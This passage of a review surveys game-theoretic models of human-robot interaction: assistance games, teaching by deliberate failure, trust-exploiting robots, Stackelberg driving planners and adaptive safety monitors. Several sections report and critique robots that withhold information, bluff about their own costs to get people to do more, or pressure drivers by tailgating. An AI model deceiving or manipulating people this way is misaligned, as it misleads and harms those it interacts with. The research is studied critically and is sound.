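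In an example of teaching from the paper, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and the robot initially considers every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person acting alone would make two staples. The robot would then conclude that the person prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. At the best equilibrium, the person makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55), whereas a person who ignored the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5.

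The same shared reward gives the robot a reason to ask questions. If it had to act without any information about $\theta$, it would make 50 of each and earn 50. If it could ask for the exact value first, it would earn about 67.8 on average. It should therefore ask whenever the penalty for asking is less than 17.8.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested teaching in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions per condition. One simulated person demonstrated the task by maximising their own immediate reward. The other chose a route that revealed more about the rewards, for example by visiting both good areas on the map instead of staying in the better one. The robot performed better after the second kind of demonstration. It learned best when it assumed that the person was fairly but not perfectly rational. It could learn nothing from the demonstration if it expected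 random behaviour, and expecting perfect rationality left it unable to distinguish between the many reward functions that would lead to the same route.

No real people took part, and the theory makes demanding assumptions about how people act. The best pair of strategies is the one that would work best if the person and the robot could agree on it before the person learned $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow such a plan.

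### What later work on assistance games adds

Early assistance games typically had about ten or fewer possible values of the reward parameter, with goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones. *AssistanceZero* (2025) is designed for much larger problems, in an environment with about $10^{400}$ possible goals.

Good strategies can be hard to find even in a small game. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are $5^{15}$ pairs of strategies, or about 30 billion. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first efficient learning algorithms with a guarantee for repeated play. The person's preference can change every round, and the assistant sees only the person's action and the resulting reward. In the long run, the person and the assistant earn at least about 63 per cent ($1-1/e$) of what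 the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

The guarantee takes effect slowly. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of rounds must rise sixteenfold to halve the bound on the average shortfall from the 63 per cent. A fourfold rise is enough if the players share a code for translating the person's actions into strategies for the assistant. The proof by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also assumes that the person follows one of the algorithms, which changes strategy rarely so that the assistant can keep up, but real people may not behave that way.

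A shared payoff does not guarantee that the robot will be open with the person. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, studied games in which neither side sees everything. They call an assistant's action *observation-interfering* if another action would have had the same effect on the world but told the person more. They found three reasons why an assistant that shares the person's goals might choose such an action:

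- It has private information and can communicate it through what it lets the person see.
- It wants to learn the person's preferences from how they choose when they know less. This reason disappears if the person plays optimally or can simply tell the assistant what they want.
- The person makes more mistakes when they know more.

The third reason, though counterintuitive, follows from the usual model of noisy choice. Suppose one route is better than another by either 3 or 9 points, with equal probability. With a rationality parameter of 1, a person who knows only the average difference of 6 picks the worse route about 0.25 per cent of the time. If they learn that the difference is 3, this rises to almost 5 per cent. Learning the actual difference never changes which route is better, but it raises the average loss from about 0.015 to 0.07 points. A designer should check that real people make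 such mistakes before letting a robot withhold information for this reason.

### When the robot knows the shared payoff better

Sometimes the person is the one who needs to learn, especially about what the robot can do. In the repeated game of *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, the robot chooses a row of a payoff table and the person responds with the column they believe is best. Each time the robot plays a row, the person learns the true payoffs in that row with probability $\alpha$. They learn nothing about the other rows.

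The experiment used a table-clearing task. The robot could knock a bin of cups off the table when it reached for a bottle, and it could not lift the farther bottle while that bottle was full of water. The participants knew neither fact at the start. Each payoff was the number of objects that ended up in the bins.

| Robot's action | Person clears cups | Person also moves the bin | Person also empties the bottle |
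|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Picks up the nearer bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Picks up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

At first, a person has no reason to do more than clear the cups. If the robot tries to pick up both bottles, it fails and the pair earn nothing in that round, but the person will probably learn to empty the bottle. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the value in the experiment, a robot that tries this can expect to earn 0, 3.6 and 3.96 over three rounds, a total of 7.56. Picking up the nearer bottle every time would earn 6.78, and doing nothing would earn 6. The robot should therefore fail deliberately in the first round. With only two rounds, it should do nothing, which would earn 4, compared with 3.8 for picking up the nearer bottle and 3.6 for failing first.

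Sixty people played three rounds each. Some worked with a robot that used this model, and the others with a robot that assumed anyone who learned anything from one action would learn the whole payoff table. The second robot picked up the nearer bottle first and then tried to pick up both, expecting the person to know about the water. In one version of the experiment, six of the ten people who worked with that robot did not empty the bottle in the second round.

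The robot that expected people to learn one row at a time earned 42 per cent more on average when it had to infer from people's actions whether they had learned. It earned 52 per cent more when the experimenter asked them after each round and entered the answer. People learned somewhat more slowly than the model predicted. After the first failure, 73 per cent emptied the bottle, compared with the predicted 90 per cent, but everyone did so by the third round.

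This is good evidence that a robot should not overestimate how much people learn from one failure. It is weaker evidence for teaching by failing, because the study did not include a robot that told people to empty the bottle. People who followed that advice and moved the bin could have earned 4 in every round.

### When showing what the robot can do costs too much

*Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey, 2023) studies a robot and a person who share a payoff, where the person does not know whether the robot is capable or limited. A *transparent* robot moves in ways that reveal its type, while an *opaque* robot leaves the person with the same belief whichever type it is. In simulations, opaque behaviour was more often optimal when the interaction was short or the person learned slowly, because a transparent robot then had too little time to make up the payoff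 it lost by revealing its type.

In an online study, 30 people shared control of a simulated car with such robots, and in another, 13 people built block towers with a robot arm. Both groups earned more with the opaque robot. The tower builders identified the opaque robot's type 48 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, and the transparent robot's type 75 per cent of the time. Neither group clearly preferred either robot.

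The comparison favoured the opaque robot in two ways. The researchers gave the transparent robot a bonus for revealing its type, so it was no longer maximising the score they measured. In the tower task, the pair also earned points for choosing matching blocks, and the opaque robot was easier to predict because it chose the same block whatever its type. The results therefore show that movements that reveal a robot's type can lower the score, but they do not show that people are better off knowing less. A label on the robot could have given people the same information without using up any of its movements.

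### When the person does not know the robot's own payoff

In both kinds of common-payoff game, the robot has no reason to leave the person with a belief that hurts them. That changes when the payoffs differ. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* compares four strategies for a robot whose payoff the person does not know:

- The *Nash* robot acts as though the person already knew its payoff.
- The *optimistic* robot assumes that it can make the person believe anything about its payoff.
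- The *Bayesian* robot assumes that the person is fully rational and knows that the robot may be trying to influence them.
- The *trusting-human* robot assumes that the person learns from its actions but takes them at face value, as if it were a Nash robot.

The paper, by Dylan Losey and Dorsa Sadigh, illustrates them with a person and a robot who carry plates to a table over two rounds. Each can carry up to two plates per round, but they can't both carry in the same round. Every plate on the table is worth 1 to both, and carrying $u$ plates in a round lowers the robot's payoff by $0.2u^2$ and the person's by $0.25u^2$. The person does not know the robot's coefficient, 0.2. The results below are for a person who starts out fairly confident that this coefficient is low.

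| Robot's strategy | Plates the robot carries | Plates the person carries | Robot's payoff | Person's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 2, then 2 | 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Optimistic | 0 | 2, then 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Bayesian | 2, then 2 | 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Trusting-human | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

With a trusting person, the robot carries one plate and stops. Carrying a second plate would have added 1 to the robot's payoff and subtracted three times its cost weight, so an honest robot would have stopped at one only if that weight were at least 1/3. The trusting person therefore believes that carrying is hard for the robot, and carries the next two plates. A rational person realises that a robot with a lower cost weight might also stop at one to get help. In this example, that suspicion means the robot gains nothing by stopping early, and the person gets 4 instead of 2.

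However, being rational does not always help. If the person does not know how heavily the robot is penalized for carrying and initially considers every weight from 0 to 1.5 equally likely, even a rational person carries two plates and gets a payoff of 2.

The doorway works similarly. Suppose 30 per cent of robots are urgent and an ordinary robot sounds a siren. A trusting person assumes that only urgent robots have sirens, so their estimate of the probability that the robot will go rises above 2/3. They yield, and the robot gets 4 instead of 2. A rational person realises that any robot could gain by sounding a siren, so they ignore the siren and walk through. But if 70 per cent of robots were urgent, the rational person would yield to an ordinary robot too, with or without a siren.

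### What the trust experiments found

Losey and Sadigh also simulated a person and a robot pushing a table towards a goal. The trusting-human robot first pulled the table the wrong way. This convinced the simulated person that the robot put little weight on reaching the goal compared with saving effort, so the person took over. Both the robot's cost and the person's cost were lower than with the Nash or optimistic strategy.

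The simulated people gained partly because they started out thinking that the robot put a weight of about 0.1 on its effort, when the real weight was about 5. They were waiting for help that would not have come, and the robot's pull was an exaggerated signal that they should do more themselves. When the simulated person did not learn from the robot's movements, the pull could waste effort and leave the robot worse off than the other strategies would.

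Ten people then balanced a simulated pendulum on a cart with a robot's help. One version of the robot always pushed the pendulum upright. The other unbalanced it at the start to get people more involved. With the second robot, people controlled the cart for more of the time, but the pendulum stayed upright for less of it. Their average agreement that the robot's goal was to keep the pendulum upright was 3.45 out of 7 for the second robot and 5.60 for the first, although both robots had that goal. They were about equally confident that they understood the two robots.

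The survey is better evidence that the robot misled people than the extra effort is, because a tipping pendulum gives anyone more to do, whatever they believe about the robot. Losey and Sadigh set the robot's behaviour by hand, taking inspiration from their model, so the experiment did not test the strategy that the model would have calculated. They suggest that robots could use this approach in rehabilitation to stop patients from relying too much on help. A patient might agree to this in advance, unlike a pedestrian who happens to meet a bluffing delivery robot.

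### What changes without a common payoff

Teaching the robot also becomes risky for the person. In an assistance game, if the robot asks whether the person is in a hurry, the person can safely tell the truth. At the doorway, a robot with its own payoffs could use an honest "no" as a reason to go first. People would then have a reason to say "yes" every time, and the robot would learn nothing from asking.

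A designer can remove the robot's motive for bluffing by changing its payoff. A robot that gives enough weight to the person's payoff prefers to let them through, so it gains nothing by appearing to be in a hurry. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, instead give the robot a bonus when the person's trust rises and a penalty when it falls. Over the whole interaction, the bonuses and penalties largely cancel, leaving the difference between the final and initial trust scores, so the designer can limit how much task performance the robot will give up for trust.

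Guo and colleagues tested the bonus for trust only in a simulated search-and-rescue mission, where trust depended on how well the robot performed. Real people may also trust a robot because it has a reassuring voice or a friendly face, so a robot could earn the bonus without performing well.

### Whether transparency or repeated play protects the person

If a label reliably identified urgent robots, the person could yield only to them. But the operator of a non-urgent robot would gain by using the same label, so someone other than the operator has to check it. The pendulum study suggests that people cannot check the label just by watching the robot, since participants felt they understood a robot whose goal they had misjudged.

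Even a truthful label protects people only from false beliefs. A robot that has visibly committed to going first still gets a payoff of 4 when the person knows all its payoffs. Similarly, the machine in the cursor experiments could steer people to its own optimum even if they knew its costs, because they only had to respond to its policy. Protecting people from this kind of influence would require disclosing the robot's policy as well as its payoff, and giving them some way to object to that policy.

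Experience can teach people when a robot is bluffing. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) had 45 people online and 10 in a driving simulator meet an autonomous car 36 times, on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The car's payoff rewarded it for slowing them down, and it treated every encounter as a new Stackelberg game with itself as leader. By the end, the online participants passed it more often, except at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded even at the start. The simulator participants also made more progress by the end. They had practised to an expert level before meeting the car, so better driving is unlikely to explain much of the change.

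But the robot can learn too. Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) found in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* that robots kept their influence for longer when they made their actions harder to anticipate. The robot in the 2025 paper predicts how its actions will change the person's future behaviour. In studies with 11 and 20 people, it maintained its influence across more than 25 encounters better than robots using existing methods did.

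Repeated play can give a robot a reason to keep going when the person does not yield. Suppose the person at the doorway judges the robot by its record and starts as if they had seen it go once and wait twice. If the robot goes four times in a row, its record is five goes out of seven, which is above 2/3, and the person begins to yield. The robot loses 8 points in the four collisions compared with waiting, but it then gains 2 points in every encounter and is ahead from the ninth onwards. A robot that has to brake for people can't build up such a record, so the person here is protected by the safety rule but not by experience alone.

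People also learn less from repetition when they meet a different robot each time. A pedestrian may see one company's robots twice a year, while the company can collect data from every doorway its robots pass through.

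## Several equilibria in traffic and shared workspaces

A person and a robot can know each other's payoffs and still collide, because the payoffs do not determine which of several equilibria they will play. At the doorway, both go and get 0 if each acts on the Nash equilibrium that favours them, and both wait and get 1 if each acts on the one that favours the other.

Similar problems arise wherever people and robots compete for space. When two cars merge into one lane, or two arms reach across the same table, one has to go first. Şahin Ippoliti, Daudrich and colleagues (2023), in *A Real Bottleneck Scenario with a Wizard of Oz Automated Vehicle*, studied this problem on a real road, where drivers met a supposedly automated car at a narrow passage. Their keywords include "game of chicken", a game in which each driver wants the other to give way and both do worst if neither does.

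Continuous movement adds equilibria. If a robot and a pedestrian walk towards each other, they can pass on the left or on the right, and once they have started on either side, neither gains from a small change of path. A numerical solver that improves an initial guess usually finds only the nearest equilibrium, and its output doesn't show that another exists. In *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020) had a simulated robot infer which equilibrium the people around it were aiming for. This made its predictions of their paths more accurate, and when it aligned its own plan with that equilibrium, every player's payoff improved.

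### Choosing an equilibrium at a shared table

Bansal and colleagues use the term *parallel play* for people and robots pursuing separate goals in a shared space. Psychologists use it for young children who play beside each other instead of together. In Bansal and colleagues' task, two simulated robot arms move over the same flat surface, and each has to pick up its own object and take it to its own destination. Their program controls one arm, while a person, or another program standing in for a person, controls the other.

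The program plans in four steps:

1. It generates eight plans for each arm, one of which is to stay still. This gives 64 pairs of plans.
2. It simulates every pair. Each player's cost is the time that player takes to finish, or infinity if the arms collide.
3. It finds the Nash equilibria and discards any that are worse for both players than another equilibrium.
4. It estimates how likely each remaining equilibrium is, picks the likeliest and carries out the first part of its own plan. Then it starts again from the new positions.

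If the robot has a route to its goal, there is at least one equilibrium, in which the robot takes its fastest route and the person takes the fastest route that avoids the robot, even if that means staying still. Neither can do better by changing only their own route. Swapping the roles often gives another equilibrium that favours the person.

To estimate which equilibrium the person is playing, the program multiplies two probabilities. One comes from a social norm that the designer chooses in advance. For an equilibrium $a$ with costs $c_H(a)$ and $c_R(a)$, it is proportional to

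$$\exp\left(-k\,\min\{c_H(a),\,c_R(a)\}\right),$$

where $k$ is a constant. This favours the equilibrium in which one of the players finishes soonest, so whoever has the shortest clear path tends to go first. The other probability comes from the person's behaviour. The program compares the movements so far with the equilibria available at the start, and infers whether the person tends towards equilibria that favour them or towards those that favour the robot.

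Suppose that the person needs 3 seconds to get through the doorway if they go first, and the robot needs 4 seconds if it goes first. With $k=1$, the probability under the norm that the person goes first is 73 per cent. If the person then hesitates, and this hesitation is five times as likely when the robot is to go first as when the person is, the probability that the robot goes first rises to 65 per cent, and the robot goes.

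A robot that picks the most likely equilibrium ignores what happens if its guess is wrong. With the original doorway payoffs, the robot should go if the probability that the person will go is below 60 per cent. If a collision gave the robot −100 instead of 0, it should go only if that probability is below about 3 per cent. The infinite penalty for collisions in Bansal and colleagues' method rules out pairs of plans that collide, but it does not make the robot more careful when it is unsure which equilibrium the person is playing.

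### What happened when people controlled the other arm

Bansal and colleagues first ran 30 trials with simulated people, who were defensive, selfish or norm-following. They compared their robot with three others:

- The *defensive* robot planned for the worst the person might do, so it often waited.
- The *selfish* robot always picked the equilibrium that was best for itself.
- The *norm-following* robot used the norm but did not learn from the person's behaviour.

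The defensive robot took the longest but caused the fewest safety stops, in which the simulator halts the arms just before a collision. The selfish robot was much faster but caused the most stops. The robot that inferred the equilibrium was slightly faster than the selfish one and caused fewer stops than the selfish and norm-following robots. However, the simulated people followed the same three strategies as the comparison robots, so they mostly chose among the equilibria that the program searched for.

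In a pilot study, four people each did the task with a partner who always behaved naturally. When the participants deliberately acted selfishly or defensively, the partner adapted, and the pair took about the same total time.

Six people from a university campus then worked with the robots. They steered their arm with a gamepad and practised until they felt comfortable. Each did six trials with the defensive robot, six with the selfish one and six with the one that inferred the equilibrium, in an order that varied between participants. They knew they might work with different robots but not how the robots differed.

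As Bansal and colleagues predicted, their robot was faster than the defensive one. The defensive robot took 36.2 per cent more time than the selfish robot, which took about as long as their robot. They also predicted fewer collisions than with the selfish robot, but their robot caused the most safety stops. The selfish and defensive robots caused similarly few, and two people working together caused the fewest. The researchers ran no significance tests because they had only six participants, so both results are tentative.

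The paper's main explanation is that people learned what to expect from the robots with fixed habits. Over the six trials, stops became rarer with the selfish and defensive robots, but not with the robot that kept adapting. The robot could also act faster than a person using a gamepad, so people who met the selfish robot may have realised that letting it finish first was easier.

If this explanation is right, a robot can make coordination harder by trying to match the person while the person is trying to match the robot. Suppose both players at the doorway always choose the best response to the other's last move. If they both go the first time, they both wait the next time, then both go again, and each averages 0.5. If the robot always waited instead, the person would soon go every time, getting 5 while the robot got 2. A robot can therefore also select an equilibrium by being consistent,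 although a consistently selfish robot selects the one that gives it the higher payoff.

### A car that plans on its influence

At 30 metres per second, a car has less room for trial and error. The usual way to plan around another driver is to predict where they will go and stay out of their way. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, argue that this makes a car defensive and hard to read, because it ignores how the driver will react to the car. Their planner treats the driver as the follower in a Stackelberg game. With $x_0$ as the starting state and $u_R$ and $u_H$ as the plans of the car and the driver, Sadigh and colleagues have the car solve

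$$\max_{u_R} R_R\left(x_0,\,u_R,\,u_H^*(u_R)\right), \qquad u_H^*(u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x_0,\,u_R,\,u_H).$$

The driver's reward $R_H$ is learned by inverse reinforcement learning. A car that treats the driver as a moving obstacle merges behind them, while a car that plans with a model of the driver's response merges in front because it predicts that they will brake. In other situations, the planner had the car block two lanes to make a driver move to a third, or back up slightly at an intersection so that the driver would go first. These behaviours came from maximising the car's reward under the driver model, and nobody had programmed them explicitly.

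This approach lets the car choose the equilibrium, as a robot does when it leads at the doorway. It works only if the driver accepts the role of follower. The user study suggested that the car could produce the reactions it aimed for, in line with the driving-simulator results in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, an overview of this research, describes the resulting driving as more assertive, more efficient and, in many settings, safer.

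The car can also test the driver before relying on them. In related work from 2016, Sadigh and colleagues added a reward for actions that reduce the car's uncertainty about the driver, such as whether they are paying attention. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) combines such tests with planning that accounts for the car's influence on the driver.

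### Letting the driver react at every step

In *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues object that the 2016 planner models the driver as a pure follower who knows the car's whole future path and treats it as fixed. Real drivers cannot see the car's plan for the next few seconds, and they may also try to influence the car.

Fisac and colleagues' planner has two levels. A *strategic* game covers the next five seconds in half-second steps. At each step the car acts, then the driver sees that action and responds according to the usual noisy-choice rule. The planner works backwards from the last step to calculate a value for every state. A *tactical* planner then calculates the car's detailed movement for only the next half second, using a more accurate model of the vehicles, and adds the strategic value of the state where that movement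 ends.

The strategic game is manageable only because it simplifies the driving. In one version, the driver stays in the left lane, and a state consists of the distance between the cars, their difference in speed and the automated car's sideways position. The researchers calculated the resulting table of about 74,000 states in advance. Allowing the driver to change lanes raises the number of states to about 227,000.

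Fisac and colleagues tried the planner on a simulated two-lane highway with one simulated driver.

| Manoeuvre | Tactical planner alone | With the strategic game |
|---|---|---|
| Merge in front, starting ahead of the driver | Merged slowly | Merged quickly |
| Merge in front, starting behind in the other lane | Passed but did not merge | Passed and merged |
| Overtake, starting behind in the same lane | Accelerated, then braked and stayed behind | Overtook |

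The longer horizon does not fully explain the difference. When the researchers extended the tactical planner to two seconds and started its search from several paths, it still failed to overtake. With a driver who kept to a slow, constant speed, the planner repeatedly predicted that the driver would speed up, and the car then had to brake hard. The researchers also added the 2016 method's estimate of how the driver would adjust to each change in the car's plan. With that addition, the car in the harder merge moved over before it had passed the driver, and the two vehicles collided.

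The car's confidence in the driver model also affected whether it overtook. It overtook when the driver's rationality parameter was 1 and stayed behind when the parameter was below 0.3. To see why, suppose that the robot leads in the doorway example and that a collision gives it −10. If the person's rationality parameter is 1, they yield to a moving robot 88 per cent of the time, and the robot expects 2.3 from going and 2.0 from waiting. At 0.3, they yield only 65 per cent of the time, and the robot expects −1.0 from going and 1.8 from waiting.

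The strategic game did better in these tests, but success meant the automated car getting in front. The car was rewarded for being ahead of the driver, and when the driver could change lanes, the car first closed in from behind to pressure them into moving over. Fisac and colleagues point out that the designer's choice of reward determines how aggressive the car is. The driver was simulated and could accurately predict the car's path half a second ahead, so the tests do not show how people would respond to being tailgated by an automated car.

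The planner also does not infer which of several equilibria a driver is playing. The car still moves first, but its lead lasts only for each half-second step. With this order of moves, working backwards normally gives a single solution.

### Measuring how much a driver cares about others

The car could instead estimate how much weight the driver puts on other people's payoffs. Psychologists call this weight a person's *social value orientation* and usually express it as an angle $\varphi$:

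$$\text{utility} = \cos\varphi \times \text{own payoff} + \sin\varphi \times \text{other's payoff}.$$

At 0 degrees the person cares only about their own payoff, at 90 degrees only about the other agent's, and at 45 degrees about both equally. A negative angle means they want the other agent to do badly.

Wilko Schwarting and colleagues built a planner on this idea in *Social Behavior for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). As Bansal and colleagues describe it, the simulated car infers the driver's orientation during the encounter, includes it in the driver's cost function and computes a Nash equilibrium. This improved predictions of human driving and helped the car coordinate with people. The planner uses a local approximation that finds only one equilibrium.

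A robot that knows a person's orientation usually still can't tell which equilibrium they will play. At the doorway, a person would rather let the robot go first if their angle is above about 56 degrees. But their best responses are the same at every angle from 0 to 90 degrees, as the considerate robot's were, so both equilibria remain. Orientation determines the equilibrium only for a hostile person. Below about −27 degrees, they would rather collide than let the robot through, so they always go and the robot has to wait. For everyone else, the angle is a clue to what they want, but the robot still needs a norm, a signal or evidence from their movements.

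### Planners since 2019

Later work relaxes different assumptions of these planners. In *How Shall I Drive?* (2019), the car considers all the Nash equilibria and infers both what the human driver intends and how the driver expects the car to move. The second inference matters because a driver who brakes may be waiting for the car to go, and if the car also brakes, both will be stopped.

In *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games*, Soltanian and Zhang study encounters in which the two sides may not know each other's costs, so each may be learning about the other as they interact.

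Real intersections also have more than two road users. If a car treats all of them as players in one game, the game quickly becomes too large to solve, but if it plays a separate game with each, it can wait and yield unnecessarily. *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) maps which road users affect one another and includes only a few of them as players. In simulated intersection crossings, this method needed less computation than a game with everyone and caused less unnecessary waiting than separate games.

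Much of this evidence still comes from simulated drivers. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a virtual-reality study in which people drove through intersections and encountered an automated car that responded to their driving.

### Cars and trucks sharing a freeway

Traffic data can show whether human drivers reach the better equilibrium without anyone planning it. Chen, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Evidence and Quantification of Cooperation of Driving Agents in Mixed Traffic Flow*, looked for this in recordings of a California freeway where all the vehicles had human drivers.

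The game has two players, cars as a group and trucks as a group. Each bids for a share of the road's width to maximize its speed. If the bids total no more than the full width, the groups separate and each travels at its own speed. Otherwise, they mix and travel at the same speed.

Suppose that cars, if separated from trucks, would need 70 per cent of the road's width to match the speed of mixed traffic, and trucks would need 15 per cent. The remaining 15 per cent could make either group or both faster. Any division of this space is an equilibrium, because a group that bids for more causes the traffic to mix and a group that bids for less slows itself down. These equilibria are Pareto-optimal. But mixing is also an equilibrium, because if each group bids for the whole road, neither can separate the traffic by lowering its own bid.

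Chen and colleagues used 45 minutes of recordings and concentrated on three middle lanes, where drivers had fewer reasons to change lanes other than to gain speed. They counted the traffic as cooperative when neither group's average speed was below the predicted mixed speed and at least one group's was above it. The model gave a surplus at all observed densities, but the traffic was cooperative in only 13.83 per cent of cases. Cooperation was more common when traffic was lighter. Trucks received about 19 per cent of the surplus and cars about 81 per cent, although trucks made up only about 4 per cent of the traffic even after adjusting for their size.

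The result is suggestive, but it depends on estimates from very few trucks. The filtered data contained 39 trucks and only three cases of one truck following another, which the researchers used to estimate the trucks' basic relation between speed and density. Their speed models were also off by several miles per hour on average, so prediction errors may explain why some of the traffic appeared to move faster than the mixed speed. Even a correct count would not show that drivers had agreed to share the road, since "cooperative" here describes only the resulting speeds.

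### Trusting the game only while it predicts well

A car that misjudges the equilibrium needs a way to avoid a collision. A *safety monitor* watches the planner and takes over the controls when a crash is about to become unavoidable. The standard design treats the encounter as a zero-sum game in which the other driver may do anything their vehicle physically can, including steering into the car. The monitor computes the set of states from which the car could not escape such a driver and takes over at the edge of that set. This prevents collisions, but the monitor may abort a merge even when the other driver is making room.

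*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) keeps the zero-sum calculation but limits the human driver's actions in it. A general-sum Stackelberg model predicts the driver's likely movements, once with the driver as leader and once as follower. The safety monitor excludes movements with a probability below 0.001 and protects the autonomous car against the strongest acceleration, braking and steering among those that remain.

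It also keeps checking whether the model fits, using the past two seconds of driving to update the probabilities that the driver is leading or following and that the driver's rationality parameter is 0.1, 1 or 20. When the driver behaves as the game predicts, the higher values become more likely and the monitor has fewer movements to guard against. When the driver does something unlikely under the model in either role, 0.1 becomes more likely. The model then treats the driver's choices as close to random, and the monitor again guards against almost every movement.

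In the doorway example, suppose the robot knows that the person is a follower and starts with equal probabilities for the three values. If the robot goes and the person goes too, this single observation raises the probability of 0.1 from 33 to 79 per cent. If the person waits, the probability falls only to 23 per cent, because even a person who chose almost at random would wait about half the time. One wrong prediction therefore lowers the robot's confidence in its model more than one correct prediction raises it.

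Tian and colleagues compared their monitor with the worst-case one in simulation, running 20 encounters for each kind of driver in each setting. No collisions occurred with either monitor.

| Simulated driver | Setting | Override rate, worst-case monitor | Override rate, adaptive monitor | Gain in the car's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the game model | Roundabout | 23.3 | 4.7 | 27.8% |
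| Follows the game model | Highway | 28.3 | 9.2 | 24.3% |
| Follows it imperfectly | Roundabout | 29.8 | 7.3 | 18.3% |
| Follows it imperfectly | Highway | 43.2 | 17.4 | 14.8% |
| Ignores the car | Roundabout | 42.1 | 41.7 | 0.1% |
| Ignores the car | Highway | 64.8 | 62.3 | 0.1% |

The game model and the check on its fit both mattered. When the monitor used the game model without checking its fit, the car collided in 25 per cent of its encounters with the driver who ignored it. When the monitor checked the fit of a model in which drivers do not react to the car, there were no collisions, but it stepped in about as often as the worst-case monitor. The full method earned the car 29 per cent more reward than this version without the game. However, the driver in that comparison was a program that followed the game model, so the gain does not show how much a game would help with real people.

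Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded encounters between pairs of human drivers, treating one car in each as the robot. Their adaptive monitor guarded needlessly against fewer movements than the worst-case monitor and classed fewer encounters as unsafe. This is evidence that real driving stays closer to the adaptive monitor's limits than to the worst case. But the recorded drivers were reacting to another person, and their paths could not change in response to anything the monitor would have made the robot car do.

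The simulated drivers also behaved the same way throughout each encounter. A harder test would be a driver who gives way for several seconds, so that the monitor becomes less conservative, and then stops giving way. The guarantee against collisions holds only while the driver stays within the limits the monitor has set, and the monitor can widen those limits only after it detects unexpected behavior.

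## How closely people follow the models

A safety monitor can check a game model against one driver, but testing how well such models describe people in general requires experiments. A model can be wrong about how people choose, for example by assuming they always pick their best response. It can also be wrong about what they want. The doorway model gives the person a payoff of 5 for going first whether they meet a delivery robot or a colleague on crutches, and most people would treat the two differently.

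### A prisoner's dilemma played with forces

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each of two players can cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the classic story, two suspects get 3 years in prison each if they vouch for each other and 7 years each if they accuse each other. If only one accuses, the accuser goes free and the other gets 10 years. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to accuse.

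In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009) used resisting forces in place of the prison sentences in the prisoner's dilemma. Two people sat side by side, and each pushed a robotic handle forward to a bar 5 to 20 centimetres away. They could touch the 15-centimetre-wide bar at any point, with one end standing for cooperation, the other for defection, and a gradual change in between. A simulated spring resisted each push, and its stiffness depended on both players' sideways positions. With the bar 10 centimetres away, each player felt 5.7 newtons of resistance if both cooperated and 13.3 if both defected. If only one defected, that player felt no resistance and the other felt 19 newtons.

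The researchers asked participants to do the task as easily as possible, and a divider hid the other player's arm and cursor. Eight pairs played 20 sets of 40 trials. The end that stood for defection could change between sets, so players had to relearn it by feel. Another eight people played both roles at once, with a handle in each hand.

At the start of a set, players in both conditions chose roughly at random. By the last 20 trials, all eight pairs strongly favoured mutual defection, and all eight people playing with both hands strongly favoured mutual cooperation. The two-handed results show that people could find the cooperative solution by feel, but those players felt both springs, whereas each member of a pair felt only one.

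In a second game, two players moved a virtual mass, one responsible for how far it went north and the other for how far it went east. Suppose the target is one unit in each direction. If each player pulls only in their own direction, each must pull a distance of 1. If both pull diagonally, each must pull only 0.71, because each pull also helps the other player. But a player whose partner pulls diagonally needs to pull only 0.5 in their own direction, which leaves the partner short of the target. It is therefore a Nash equilibrium for each player to pull only in their own direction, but not for both to pull diagonally.

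Pairs tended towards the Nash solution and two-handed players towards the diagonal, though both varied a lot. The size of this experiment is uncertain. The paper's methods section lists eight pairs and eight individuals, which fits its total of 48 participants, but a figure caption lists four of each.

Both games support the assumption that people who share a physical task reduce their own effort and end up near a Nash equilibrium. They provide much less evidence about whether people reason strategically. In the force dilemma, moving towards the defecting end lowers a player's resistance whatever position the partner takes, so trial and error is enough to reach the equilibrium, as it was in the cursor games of Chasnov and colleagues.

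The results also don't show that people are selfish, because the players did not know that their movements affected anyone else. Braun and colleagues point out that people cooperate almost half the time when they play the dilemma with payoffs they can see, and suggest repeating the experiment while showing each player the force on the other. Two people carrying a table can usually see each other struggling, so they may help each other more than these pairs did.

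### Noisy players and shallow reasoners

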